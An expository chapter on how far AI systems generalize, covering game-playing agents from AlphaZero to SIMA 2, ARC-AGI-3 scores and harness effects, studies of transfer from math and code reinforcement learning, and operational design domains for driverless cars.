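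The algorithm was now general, but Silver and colleagues still trained a separate instance of AlphaZero for each game, starting each time from random parameters. The table shows why the same network could not have moved from one game to the next. A network that takes 17 grids as input cannot accept a chess position, and one with 362 possible outputs cannot represent most chess moves. Nothing that AlphaZero learned in 44 million games of chess helped it with shogi. On Chollet's scale, each trained network still generalised only locally, and the researchers made the move to a new domain themselves.

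Moving from one board game to three was a difference of kind by the definition used here, though a very small one, because the objective had to change to allow for draws. No amount of computing power would have made AlphaGo Zero account for draws, but once the developers had rewritten the objective and described the new boards and moves, only training remained. *Learning to Play* concludes that the three games' patterns of moves do not differ enough to require a different kind of program.

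### MuZero works without a simulator

AlphaZero still needed the rules of each game. When it searched through possible sequences of moves, it used a simulator to compute the resulting board, the legal moves and whether the game was over. An engineer can write such a simulator for chess in a day or so, but nobody can write a perfect one for a busy street.

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced the simulator inside the search with a neural network. Their system, MuZero, has three parts:

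s⁰ = h(observations)

rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ)

MuZero's first function, h, turns the board or the recent screen images into a list of numbers called a hidden state. The second, g, takes a hidden state and an imagined action, and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state. The third, f, suggests further actions and estimates how well the game will go. By applying g repeatedly, MuZero can look several moves ahead without making moves in the real game.

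In training, the system compares its network's predictions over five imagined steps with the rewards, results and search outcomes it later recorded. The hidden state doesn't have to reproduce the board or the screen, so the network can ignore a cloud that drifts across the background of a video game and never affects the score.

The researchers also dropped AlphaZero's assumption of two players and one result at the end of the game, because most video games have a single player who earns points along the way. They then trained MuZero on 57 games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s console whose games researchers use as a standard test.

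MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. Across 57 Atari games, its median score was 2,041%, where 0% is random play and 100% is a human tester's score. The previous best system, R2D2, had a median of 1,921%, and MuZero beat it on 42 of the games.

MuZero still got some help with the rules. The environment supplied the rewards and the legal moves in the current position, though not the legal moves in the positions MuZero imagined. In chess, Schrittwieser and colleagues gave it the last 100 positions instead of the last eight so that it could predict draws correctly. Chess is drawn after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, so knowing that rule would help in choosing the number of positions.

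The learned model was also better in some domains than in others. In Go, MuZero did as well as a program with a perfect simulator, even when it searched for about a hundred times as long as it had in training. In Atari, longer searches improved its scores only slightly and stopped helping at around 100 simulations per search, perhaps because its model of those games was less accurate. It scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge, where a player must do many things correctly before earning any points. It also needed 20 billion frames, or more than ten years of play at the console's 60 frames a second.

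Replacing the rules with a learned model was a larger change than dropping the use of board symmetry or accounting for draws, because AlphaZero could not have played an Atari game without a simulator, however long it trained. But MuZero, like AlphaZero, was trained separately on each game.

### Putting many Atari games in one network

Atari games are easier to combine than board games because they share a screen format and a joystick with at most 18 actions, but their scores differ widely in scale. A point in Pong is worth 1, while a single good move in some other games earns thousands. If one network learns both kinds of game, the high-scoring ones can dominate its training, much as badly scaled rewards caused interference among Meta-World's robot tasks.

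DeepMind's early Atari agents avoided the problem by clipping rewards, which turns every positive reward into 1 and every negative reward into −1. Clipping changes the objective. In Ms. Pac-Man, a pellet is worth 10 points and a ghost at least 200, but clipping makes them worth the same, so the agent has no extra reason to hunt ghosts.

PopArt, a method that Hado van Hasselt and colleagues introduced in 2016, rescales the scores instead. For each game it keeps a running average μ of the returns (the total rewards that follow from each point in play) and a measure σ of how much they vary. The network then learns to predict

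n = (G − μ) / σ

where G is the actual return. Suppose returns in one game average 10 with a spread of 5, and in another they average 10,000 with a spread of 5,000. A move that does 5 points better than average in the first game and one that does 5,000 points better in the second both come out as 1. Without rescaling, the second would produce an error a thousand times as large.

Rescaling creates a difficulty of its own, because μ and σ change as the agent improves. Say the network outputs 0.4 for a position in the second game, which stands for 10,000 + 0.4 × 5,000 = 12,000 points. If the average then rises to 12,000 and the spread to 6,000, the same output would stand for 14,400 points, though the network has learned nothing new about the position. PopArt therefore adjusts the network's last layer at the same moment. The new output is

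(5,000 × 0.4 + 10,000 − 12,000) / 6,000 = 0

which still stands for 12,000 points. The name is short for "preserving outputs precisely, while adaptively rescaling targets".

Matteo Hessel and colleagues tested PopArt in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) by training one agent on all 57 games. Its median score was about 110% of the human level. IMPALA, the same learning system without PopArt, reached about 60%, even with clipped rewards. But IMPALA's median was 192% when it trained a separate network for each game, according to a table of earlier results compiled by Schrittwieser and colleagues. The single agent with PopArt played competently but still scored well below the specialized networks.

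PopArt also reflects a judgement about what the agent is for. A shared network has limited capacity, so its developers have to decide how much a point in Pong is worth compared with a point in Ms. Pac-Man, a question that doesn't arise for a system that plays only Pong. PopArt treats one σ in any game as equal to one σ in any other. This is reasonable for a benchmark that weights all games equally, but the games themselves don't require it.

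### Gato turned every task into tokens

*A Generalist Agent* (2022), by Scott Reed and colleagues at DeepMind, went beyond games that share a screen and joystick. It described Gato, a single network that used the same roughly 1.2 billion parameters to play Atari games, caption photographs, hold a simple conversation and stack blocks with a real robot arm.

Gato's developers converted all of these tasks into one format, a sequence of tokens like a language model's. They cut images into small square patches and wrote each button press as a whole number. They assigned each continuous quantity, such as the angle of a robot's joint, to one of 1,024 bins and used the bin's number as the token. Gato then learned to predict the next token of text or action in a recording. At the start of a task, the developers could give it part of a successful attempt to indicate which task to do.

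Gato avoided the problem of different reward scales because it didn't learn from rewards. For the control tasks, it mostly imitated recordings of specialist agents that DeepMind had already trained by reinforcement learning. Gato therefore needed a specialist for nearly every game it learned, and adding a new game would have required another.

Gato reached at least half of the specialist's score on more than 450 of 604 tasks. It did at least as well as the average human on 23 of 51 Atari games, while a network of the same size that the developers trained only on Atari recordings beat the average human on 44. Breadth clearly hurt Gato's performance at this size. The developers expected larger networks to close the gap, which would have made it a difference of degree, but they didn't test that on the full set of tasks.

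"A Generalist Agent" tested whether Gato's training helped it learn four tasks excluded from that training. Gato usually needed fewer demonstrations of a new task than a network trained from scratch, but its earlier training gave it little or no advantage on the Atari game Boxing.

### Agents for games they have not seen

AlphaZero, MuZero and Gato were all trained on the games they played. To handle a new game without further training, an agent has to learn while it plays, using what happened earlier to decide what to try next. DeepMind's Adaptive Agent (AdA), described in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), learned to do this through reinforcement learning.

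AdA trained in a simulated three-dimensional world called XLand, where software generates the tasks. Each task has a landscape, objects, a goal and rules for what happens when objects touch. For example, the goal may be to hold a black cube that doesn't exist yet, and the agent may have to experiment to find which two objects combine to make it. AdA had several attempts at each task and kept its memory between them. Training rewarded it for doing well across those attempts, so it benefited from using the early ones to learn how things worked. Training also favoured tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for AdA at the time.

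DeepMind tested AdA, with its parameters fixed, on tasks held back from training, including 30 designed by hand. AdA adapted to these about as quickly as human players did. But the held-back tasks still came from XLand and had the same physics, kinds of object and notation for goals as the training tasks, so both sets came from the same environment in Baxter's sense.

SIMA, from 2024, moved to commercial games such as No Man's Sky and Goat Simulator 3, which different studios had made for human players. It saw the screen, used a keyboard and mouse, and followed short written instructions such as "chop down a tree". DeepMind trained versions of it that each left out one game, then tested each version on the game it had not seen. On average, they did nearly as well on that game as agents trained on it alone.

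In November 2025, DeepMind announced SIMA 2, an agent built around its general model Gemini. The first SIMA completed 31% of a set of complex tasks, compared with 71% for people, and DeepMind said SIMA 2 roughly doubled its predecessor's performance. SIMA 2 also did better than the first SIMA on two games held out of training, the Viking survival game ASKA and a research version of Minecraft. Gemini contributed knowledge from outside the games. An agent that has never played ASKA can still use facts from text, such as that axes cut wood and that people in the cold need a fire.

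That knowledge makes results on unseen games harder to interpret, because an unseen game about chopping wood is only partly new to the system. SIMA 2 also received instructions from people.

### ARC-AGI-3 hides the rules and the aim

*ARC-AGI-3* is designed to remove both kinds of help. Its environments are wordless, turn-based puzzles made of coloured shapes on a grid. They assume only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as knowing that objects persist and can be counted. Over a series of levels, the player has to find out what the actions do, what the goal is and how to reach it.

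The benchmark scores efficiency. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the score for a level is

min(1, (h / a)²)

where a is the number of actions the AI system took and h is the number taken by the second-best of ten people who were playing for the first time. A system that needs twice as many actions as that person gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Thinking is free, since only actions that change the game count, and later levels have more weight.

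People solve all 135 environments, but OpenAI estimated from the official records of play that the average human tester scored 48%. A low score is ambiguous. A system could score about 30% by finishing every level with 1.8 times the baseline number of actions or, if all levels counted equally, by matching the baseline on 30% of them and never solving the others.

This ambiguity mattered little at the release in March 2026, because no leading model could really play. The best score was 0.37% as first published, or 0.50% in the paper's April revision. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.16%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one setup and 99.9% in another. All of these are general models rather than systems built to play games.

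ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra turned an unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state and planning moves. Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. It built its model of a game within a single playthrough, whereas MuZero needed millions of games or billions of frames to build one.

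Some of the progress may have come from training on similar puzzles. The benchmark's format had been public since March, so developers could have trained later models this way without seeing the hidden puzzles. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports tests of Opus 5 on Witness, a private collection of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by much less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game built from common mechanics before making a move, but it scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on data from the same genre, though his tests can't show what data Anthropic used. If he is right, part of the ARC-AGI-3 score reflects skill that the developers had "bought", in Chollet's sense.

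### What two harnesses reveal about one model

Astra's two scores in September came from the same model in different harnesses. A harness is the software that feeds a model inputs, manages its memory and carries out its actions. ARC Prize's Standard harness carries forward whatever notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's reasoning from one request to the next, in a form outsiders can't read, and compacts long histories so the model can keep using its earlier work. The table gives scores and total costs at several reasoning levels.

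| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

The score depended heavily on the model's reasoning effort with the Standard harness, but hardly varied with effort under the Provider Adapter. One explanation is that a model that loses its reasoning has to work out much of the game again before each action, and more effort partly makes up for the loss. More effort also cost less in total because Astra finished the games in fewer actions.

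OpenAI had already examined this effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two problems with the official harness of the time. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, and it deleted the oldest part of the record once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. This score isn't directly comparable with Opus 5's 30.16%, which came from games that ARC Prize doesn't publish. OpenAI has an obvious interest in higher scores for its own models, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra point the same way.

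A harness can also raise a score by containing the answers. The Decoder reports that, in tests with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar environment with a harness that people had written for it, but 0% on an unfamiliar environment. As with Chollet's IQ-test program, the generality came from the people, who would have had to write another harness for the next game.

Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, makes a similar distinction in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He rules out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark, but accepts general settings that a company offers to all its customers and did not develop for ARC-AGI-3. He concedes that comparisons are less even when companies use different settings, but thinks this is tolerable if everyone reports the settings and the cost.

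The 99.9% is fair evidence about the system as a whole, because a memory that preserves reasoning contains nothing about any particular puzzle and would be just as useful in the next game. But the model's parameters alone don't account for the score, since the same parameters score 62.7% without that memory. The Provider Adapter both keeps the reasoning and compacts the history, so the comparison can't show how much each contributes to the difference.

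The difference in ability may also be smaller than the 37-point gap makes it seem. Because the formula squares the ratio of actions, a system that solved every level with only 26% more actions than the baseline would score about 63%. Astra probably lost its points through a mixture of unsolved levels and wasted moves instead.

ARC-AGI-3 also leaves the player an important clue, because after every action the environment returns the number of the current level along with the new picture. A player who doesn't know the aim can therefore try things until the number goes up and then work out what it did right, whereas an assistant organizing an office move gets no such number.

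## Does training on mathematics, code or one environment carry over to other domains?

After every action in ARC-AGI-3, a player can see whether it has finished a level. Reinforcement learning depends on signals of this sort, so developers of reasoning models use it mainly on problems whose answers a program can check. (A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a long series of steps before it answers.)

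Most of the experiments below use a method called GRPO. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, often 16, and a program gives each answer a reward R. The weight of each answer in training is

A = (R − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of the rewards in the group)

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and get a reward of 1, while the others get 0. Each right answer then has a weight of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, so training makes text like the right answers more likely. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem.

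Mathematics and code offer verifiable rewards. Most of what people want from a general model, such as conversation or advice, does not, and finding a reward for it is a separate problem. Developers therefore train on mathematics and code and hope that the gains carry over. They have to find out by experiment whether this happens, because multi-task theory applies only when new tasks come from the same environment as the training tasks.

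### Reinforcement learning against imitation

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download. They sorted their tests into three groups: mathematics; other reasoning, such as programming, planning and science questions; and tasks that need little reasoning, such as answering questions about a passage or following formatting instructions.

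For each test they calculated the relative gain over the model from which the developers had started:

gain = (score after training − score before) / score before

Their Transferability Index compares the gains outside mathematics with the gains in it:

TI = 100 × (average gain on the other group of tests) / (average gain on mathematics)

If a model's mathematics scores rise by 50% on average and its scores on another group of tasks rise by 10%, its index for that group is 20. A negative index means the model got worse at those tasks while improving at mathematics.

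Supervised fine-tuning usually helped with other kinds of reasoning, but all nine fine-tuned models in the detailed results had a negative index on tasks that need little reasoning, ranging from −3.1 to −166.3. Of the six models trained by reinforcement learning, five had a positive index on those tasks and the sixth had −6.8.

These models differed in more than their training method, so Huan and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison. They started with Qwen3-14B-Base, a pretrained model from Alibaba with 14 billion parameters, and trained it on 47,000 mathematics problems in two ways. For fine-tuning, a larger Qwen model wrote solutions, and the smaller one learned to imitate those that ended in the right answer. For reinforcement learning, the smaller model wrote its own solutions and received a reward when the final answer was right.

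| Test (% correct) | Before | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Following exact instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Spotting made-up information (HaluEval) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |
| Questions about a passage (CoQA) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |

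Both methods taught the model mathematics, but fine-tuning caused far more forgetting. This is likely because reinforcement learning only makes some of the model's own answers more common, while fine-tuning trains it to imitate text that another model wrote. Huan and colleagues asked trained models to write a resignation email, then counted the words that the original model would have ranked differently at the same points. They found 14 in the reinforcement-learning model's text and 158 in the fine-tuned model's. Many of the 158 were "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively", which are useful in a long calculation but not in a resignation email.

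There is weaker evidence that reinforcement learning improves performance on unrelated tasks than that it preserves it. The model trained with reinforcement learning had an index of 29.3 on tasks that need little reasoning, but most of this came from CoQA, where it scored only 10% before that training. Without CoQA, the index would be about 5.

### The same problems moved two models in opposite directions

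Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, used reinforcement learning to train two models on 48,000 problems from the same collection. One was the same Qwen model, and the other was Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model of similar size that had already been trained to follow instructions. Both improved on most mathematics tests, although Qwen gained far more. On 8 of the 14 tests outside mathematics, one model improved while the other got worse.

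| Test (%) | Qwen, before and after | Gemma, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive programming (CodeContests) | 21.0, 23.6 | 24.4, 21.0 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.4, 47.3 | 38.1, 35.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3, 66.1 | 69.3, 65.0 |
| Common sense about time (MC-TACO) | 50.0, 63.5 | 76.5, 68.1 |
| Calling software tools (ToolUse) | 30.9, 22.7 | 43.3, 52.6 |
| Following exact instructions (IFEval) | 66.2, 59.6 | 69.3, 68.1 |

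Even the two studies' Qwen results don't all agree. Huan and colleagues found that training made the model slightly better at following instructions and spotting made-up information, while Cheng and colleagues used the same model, dataset and method and found that it got worse at both. Cheng and colleagues trained for 200 steps instead of 140, but neither study tested whether that explains the difference.

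Some of the losses are failures of form. In one test, the model has to request five facts about axolotls from a piece of software. The original Qwen model wrote the correct request and stopped. After training, it wrote the same request but then made up further exchanges with the software and repeated its calls, so the answer was marked wrong. Continuing to work is useful on a hard mathematics problem, but not in this test. Other losses are more serious. The trained model accepted the claim that the magazine *First for Women* appeared before *Arthur's Magazine*, although the background text it was given dated *Arthur's Magazine* to the 1840s.

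Fine-tuning again caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning. After fine-tuning, Qwen got worse on 10 of the 14 tests outside mathematics and Gemma on all 14. Both fell to zero on a yes-or-no test of spotting made-up information. Guessing would have got some answers right, so the models had probably stopped answering in the required form. But fine-tuning improved Qwen's mathematics much more. On the 2024 AIME, an American competition with 30 problems, Qwen scored 63.0% after fine-tuning and 33.1% after reinforcement learning. Huan and colleagues had earlier found the two methods about equal on the same competition.

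The mixture of problems mattered too. When Cheng and colleagues added 5,000 programming problems to the 48,000 in mathematics, Qwen's score on competitive programming rose from 23.6% to 30.2%, its AIME mathematics score from 33.1% to 46.2%, and its planning score from 66.1% to 72.1%. But adding code didn't undo the losses in other areas, and Qwen got slightly worse at following instructions.

### One attempt or a thousand

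A higher score can mean that a model has learned to solve new problems, or that it now reliably solves problems it used to solve only occasionally. Researchers try to separate the two by letting the model attempt each problem many times. Pass@1 is the share of problems it solves in a single attempt. Pass@N is the share it solves at least once in N attempts:

Pass@N = average over problems of 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

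where p is the chance that a single attempt at a given problem succeeds.

Suppose a test has two problems, and a model solves one in 20% of attempts and the other in 1%. Its Pass@1 is 10.5%, and its Pass@1024 is almost 100%. Training then raises the first success rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero, so Pass@1 rises to 45% and Pass@1024 falls to 50%. The model is now much more useful to someone who asks once, but it can no longer solve the second problem.

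Cheng and colleagues measured both for Qwen before and after training on mathematics. BoxNet is a task from a collection of automatically generated reasoning puzzles.

| Test | Pass@1, before and after | Pass@1024, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 73.0%, 87.1% | 97.8%, 96.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 15.7%, 33.5% | 90.0%, 83.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0%, 24.0% | 76.7%, 83.3% |
| BoxNet | 3.8%, 9.9% | 34.0%, 51.0% |

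Training on mathematics narrowed the range of problems Qwen could solve on two AIME mathematics tests and widened it on BoxNet, a puzzle outside mathematics. The AIME results are weak evidence, because each is a difference of two problems out of 30, and three of the four problems responsible each changed status because of only one to three correct answers in 1,024 attempts. The BoxNet result is larger, and Gemma's Pass@1024 there also rose, from 16% to 30%, even though its Pass@1 fell.

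The loss is clearer in code. After training on the mixture of mathematics and programming problems, Qwen's Pass@1 in competitive programming rose from 19.7% to 31.6%. But it solved only 12 problems that it had never solved before, and it no longer solved 22 that it previously had. One of the 22 asks for the sum of the differences between all pairs in a list of up to 100,000 numbers. The original model solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts, and at least one of those programs sorted the list first, which makes the sum quick to compute. After training, all 1,024 programs ran out of time.

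### Transfer as a change in the mix of strategies

Cheng and colleagues propose that a model first picks a strategy and then carries it out, and that reinforcement learning mainly changes how often it picks each one. The new preferences then spill over to other tasks, to the extent that the model represents those tasks in a similar way. With two strategies and one type of training problem, their formula reduces to

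new odds = old odds × (change in odds on the training problems)ᶜ

where the odds compare the chance of picking one strategy with the chance of picking the other. The exponent c measures the overlap between the new task and the training problems in the model's internal features. It is 0 if they have nothing in common.

Suppose the two strategies are deriving a formula and trying out cases. On the training problems, the model at first picks each half of the time. The numbers in these problems are too large for trying cases, so only formulas earn rewards, and the model ends up using them 90% of the time. The odds of trying cases fall from 1 to 1/9.

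The new task is to fit six meetings into a day, which can be done by trying cases but not by using a formula. Before training, the model tried cases on this task 60% of the time, or odds of 1.5. If c is 1, the odds after training are 1.5 × 1/9, or about 0.17, so the model tries cases 14% of the time. If c is ½, it tries them 33% of the time. Assuming the model always carries out a suitable strategy correctly, its success rate falls from 60% to 14% or 33%. It is still as good at trying cases as before, but does so less often.

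If the new task had needed a formula instead, the same training with c = 1 would have raised the success rate from 40% to 86%. A model that initially preferred other strategies would have had different results again. Cheng and colleagues explain the contrast between Qwen and Gemma this way.

The same arithmetic applies to results with many attempts. At 14%, at least one of a thousand attempts would still almost certainly succeed. But if training continued until the model used formulas 99.99% of the time on the training problems, it would try cases on the meetings in only about 0.015% of attempts, and Pass@1024 would drop to about 14%. Training can also raise Pass@1024 without teaching the model a new strategy. If the right strategy for a puzzle turns up in 0.01% of attempts and training multiplies its odds by nine, Pass@1024 rises from about 10% to 60%.

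To test whether training changes the model's strategies, the researchers collected 16 answers to each of 240 questions from Qwen before and after training on mathematics. Another language model described the strategy in each answer and grouped the answers by strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming question, the original model used three strategies, and after training all 16 answers used the same one.

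But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that didn't appear among the original model's 16 answers to that question. The original model might have produced those strategies in a larger sample, so this doesn't show that the training created them. The theory doesn't show that training can't create new strategies either, because it assumes a fixed list of available strategies.

The theory also suggests that fine-tuning causes more forgetting because it favours only the strategies in the demonstrations, while reinforcement learning favours every strategy that earns rewards. A Qwen model wrote the demonstrations, which may be why fine-tuning on them caused less forgetting in Qwen than in Gemma.

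Cheng and colleagues also tested whether the benefit of further training was predictable. They fitted curves to Qwen's scores over the first 200 steps and compared them with its scores up to step 350. The curves predicted scores in mathematics well but were less reliable for programming and planning. Developers can therefore treat improvement within mathematics as a matter of degree and estimate the gain from more computing power, but they can't do this nearly as well for the domains they hope will improve without direct training.

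### Agents trained in one environment

The training problems in these studies each need a single answer. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) instead studied agents that have to take many steps. They trained a language model with 8 billion parameters in one of four text environments and tested it in the other three. In WebShop, the agent searches a simulated online shop for a product that matches a request. In Sokoban, a puzzle, it has to push a box to a target without getting the box stuck. ALFWorld has household tasks, such as taking an apple from a fridge, and SciWorld has similar but longer tasks in a laboratory.

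The model almost never succeeded in SciWorld at first, and reinforcement learning alone didn't help, presumably because nearly every group of attempts contained only failures. The researchers therefore began with supervised fine-tuning on expert demonstrations from SciWorld and the model's own attempts at ALFWorld and WebShop. The table shows success rates before and after the reinforcement learning that followed.

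| Trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 21.9% | 38.3% | 14.1% | 18.0% |
| ALFWorld | 82.5% | 30.5% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| WebShop | 17.0% | 67.0% | 9.0% | 13.8% |
| Sokoban | 20.0% | 34.0% | 49.8% | 13.0% |
| SciWorld | 19.8% | 35.8% | 12.0% | 38.2% |

In Liu and colleagues' experiments, every score outside the training environment fell. Training in SciWorld or Sokoban lowered these scores the least. Realism didn't explain the difference. Training on Sokoban's abstract grid preserved more ability on laboratory tasks than training in ALFWorld did, though ALFWorld's tasks are much more like laboratory work.

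They found two properties that went with smaller losses. The first was the amount of information in each observation, which they measured in characters. Observations averaged 1,572 characters in ALFWorld and between 2,851 and 3,114 in the other three environments. The second was the difficulty of planning, which they measured by the number of steps an attempt took, counting any failure as 50 steps. The average was 33.9 steps in WebShop and between 42.0 and 44.0 in the others. SciWorld and Sokoban were high on both measures.

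With only four environments, many other pairs of properties would fit the ranking about as well, and the researchers call this evidence indicative rather than conclusive. They did rule out the possibility that Sokoban did less damage only because the model had learned less from it. When they trained the model in Sokoban for twice as long, its success rate there rose by 68 points instead of 36, and it still kept more of its other abilities than the models trained in WebShop or ALFWorld.

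An experiment by Liu and colleagues gives better evidence for the first property. In half of the training attempts, they added irrelevant details to what the agent saw, such as "the wall is painted blue" or a monitor showing a random shopping page, but kept the tasks and rewards the same. After training in WebShop with these additions, the model succeeded in 25.8% of ALFWorld tasks instead of 17.0%, and it also did better in Sokoban and SciWorld. Its combined success rate outside WebShop was a third higher than without the additions. For training in ALFWorld and Sokoban, the improvements were 7.0% and 5.7%.

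The additions made the observations longer and more varied, and gave the agent practice in ignoring parts of them. The experiment can't separate these effects. The additions are similar to the altered images that helped ordinary training in Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's study, and take just as few resources. Letting the model reason step by step during training also preserved its performance elsewhere, even where it didn't improve performance in the training environment.

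The initial round of fine-tuning, which Liu and colleagues compare to mid-training (a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning), reduced forgetting in the domains it covered but made it worse in the one it left out. Its data covered WebShop but not Sokoban. After reinforcement learning in Sokoban, a model without this round lost 56.4% of its success rate in WebShop, while one with it lost 11.2%. After reinforcement learning in WebShop, the model without it got 2.4% better at Sokoban, while the one with it got 36.2% worse. A developer who doesn't know where people will use the system can't tell in advance which domains need protecting.

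### Why do the studies disagree?

Part of the disagreement comes from measurement. Huan and colleagues scored the untrained Qwen model at 10.7% on multiple-choice planning questions, which is worse than guessing unless there are about ten options. Cheng and colleagues scored it at 54.3% on the same benchmark. Huan and colleagues' low score was probably due to answers in the wrong format, so learning the right format would look like a huge gain in planning. Because the Transferability Index divides by the starting score, it exaggerates such gains.

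The starting models differed in prior training as well as in maker. Qwen3-14B-Base had only been pretrained, so some of its gains may come from learning to answer questions at all. Gemma and the model used by Liu and colleagues could already follow instructions, so they had less to gain from further training and more existing ability to lose. No study here tested this explanation by comparing a pretrained model with an instruction-following version of the same model.

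Breadth of training may also affect transfer. In *Gym-V*, Meng, Du and colleagues (2026) built 179 visual environments in ten categories, including logic puzzles, geometry, board games and navigation, then trained models on some categories and tested them on others. Training on categories that draw on a variety of skills transferred broadly, while training on narrow ones could make the model worse elsewhere. Both effects were stronger when a task took many turns, which may be why Liu and colleagues found losses everywhere. These results give some support to the claim in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* that agents need exposure to many environments. Meng and colleagues also found that how a task was presented could matter more than which learning algorithm was used. Adding captions to the images helped in every environment they tested, and removing a game's rules could prevent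 learning altogether.

If breadth is the main explanation, developers can widen a system by building more environments, which is a difference of degree. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) suggests changing the training objective instead. Alibaba's Qwen team trained language models to predict what an environment will show after an agent acts, using more than 10 million interaction records from seven domains, including web search, software engineering, command-line terminals and Android phones. The team reports that using this training as a warm-up for agents improved their performance on seven benchmarks.

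Prediction may transfer better than action because the right action depends on the goal. An agent that learns to buy the cheapest kettle also learns habits that are wrong for someone who wants the best one, but clicking "Buy now" has the same effect whichever kettle the shopper wants. GPT-2's developers made a similar change when they replaced a list of tasks with predicting text, and MuZero also relied on a learned model of consequences. But the Qwen team's training differed from Liu and colleagues' in breadth, amount of data and objective, so comparing the two can't show which of these made the difference.

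The software around a model, called a harness, can also affect transfer. In *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026), Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab trained a model in a harness that keeps a long document outside the model's input. The model writes code that cuts the document into pieces and sends each one to a fresh copy of a language model. The researchers trained it on one domain, such as sorting questions into types, and tested it on another that called for the same kind of division, such as identifying spam. The gains carried over to the new domain, whereas a model trained without the harness improved about as much in training but transferred poorly.

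The researchers argue that the harness breaks an unfamiliar task into familiar parts. The plan of splitting, labelling and counting is the same in both domains, and each copy of the model sees only a short passage of a kind it can already handle. This is consistent with the parity experiments of Michaud and colleagues, where networks learned a combined task much more easily if they also trained on its components. It also fits the meetings example, where training on mathematics helps or hurts depending on whether the new task needs the same strategy. But the researchers chose pairs of domains they knew shared a structure, and a developer who widens a system to office work doesn't know whether the next request will share a structure with the tasks the system was trained on.

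## What happens when driving systems and robots leave the places they were built for?

A driverless taxi has the same job in every city and only the conditions vary, whereas an office assistant's next job may be hard to predict. Household robots have to cope with both unfamiliar conditions and new chores from their owners.

### The operational design domain

Engineers limit the conditions a self-driving car has to handle by specifying where and when it may drive itself. These conditions are called the car's operational design domain (ODD). The engineering body SAE International defines the term in a standard, and its definition includes limits on geography, weather, time of day and type of road. For example, an ODD might cover the surface streets in one part of Phoenix, by day or night, except during dust storms.

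A driverless car has to deal with whatever happens within its operational design domain (ODD), because nobody on board is ready to take the wheel. If a dust storm puts it outside its ODD, the car has to notice and stop somewhere safe. An ODD makes the car easier to check, much as the strict expenses policy made the sales representative's claims easier to check. But it only limits the conditions the car drives in. It can't rule out events such as a ladder falling off a van, which can happen on any street.

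### Waymo's expansion from Phoenix to Denver

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, began as a Google project in 2009. It launched its first commercial service in 2018 in the suburbs south-east of Phoenix, where the roads are wide and the weather is mostly dry, and opened driverless rides there to the public in 2020. San Francisco was harder because it has hills, fog, double-parked vans and crowds of pedestrians, and Waymo didn't open its service to everyone there until 2024.

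Freeways came later still, although they have no pedestrians or traffic lights. In November 2025 Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area, after millions of miles of freeway driving, according to Electrek. *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways* explains that the cars have to plan further ahead and react faster at higher speeds. A car's braking distance grows with the square of its speed, so at 65 miles an hour it needs nearly seven times the distance it needs at 25. Finding a safe place to stop is also much harder on a freeway than on a side street.

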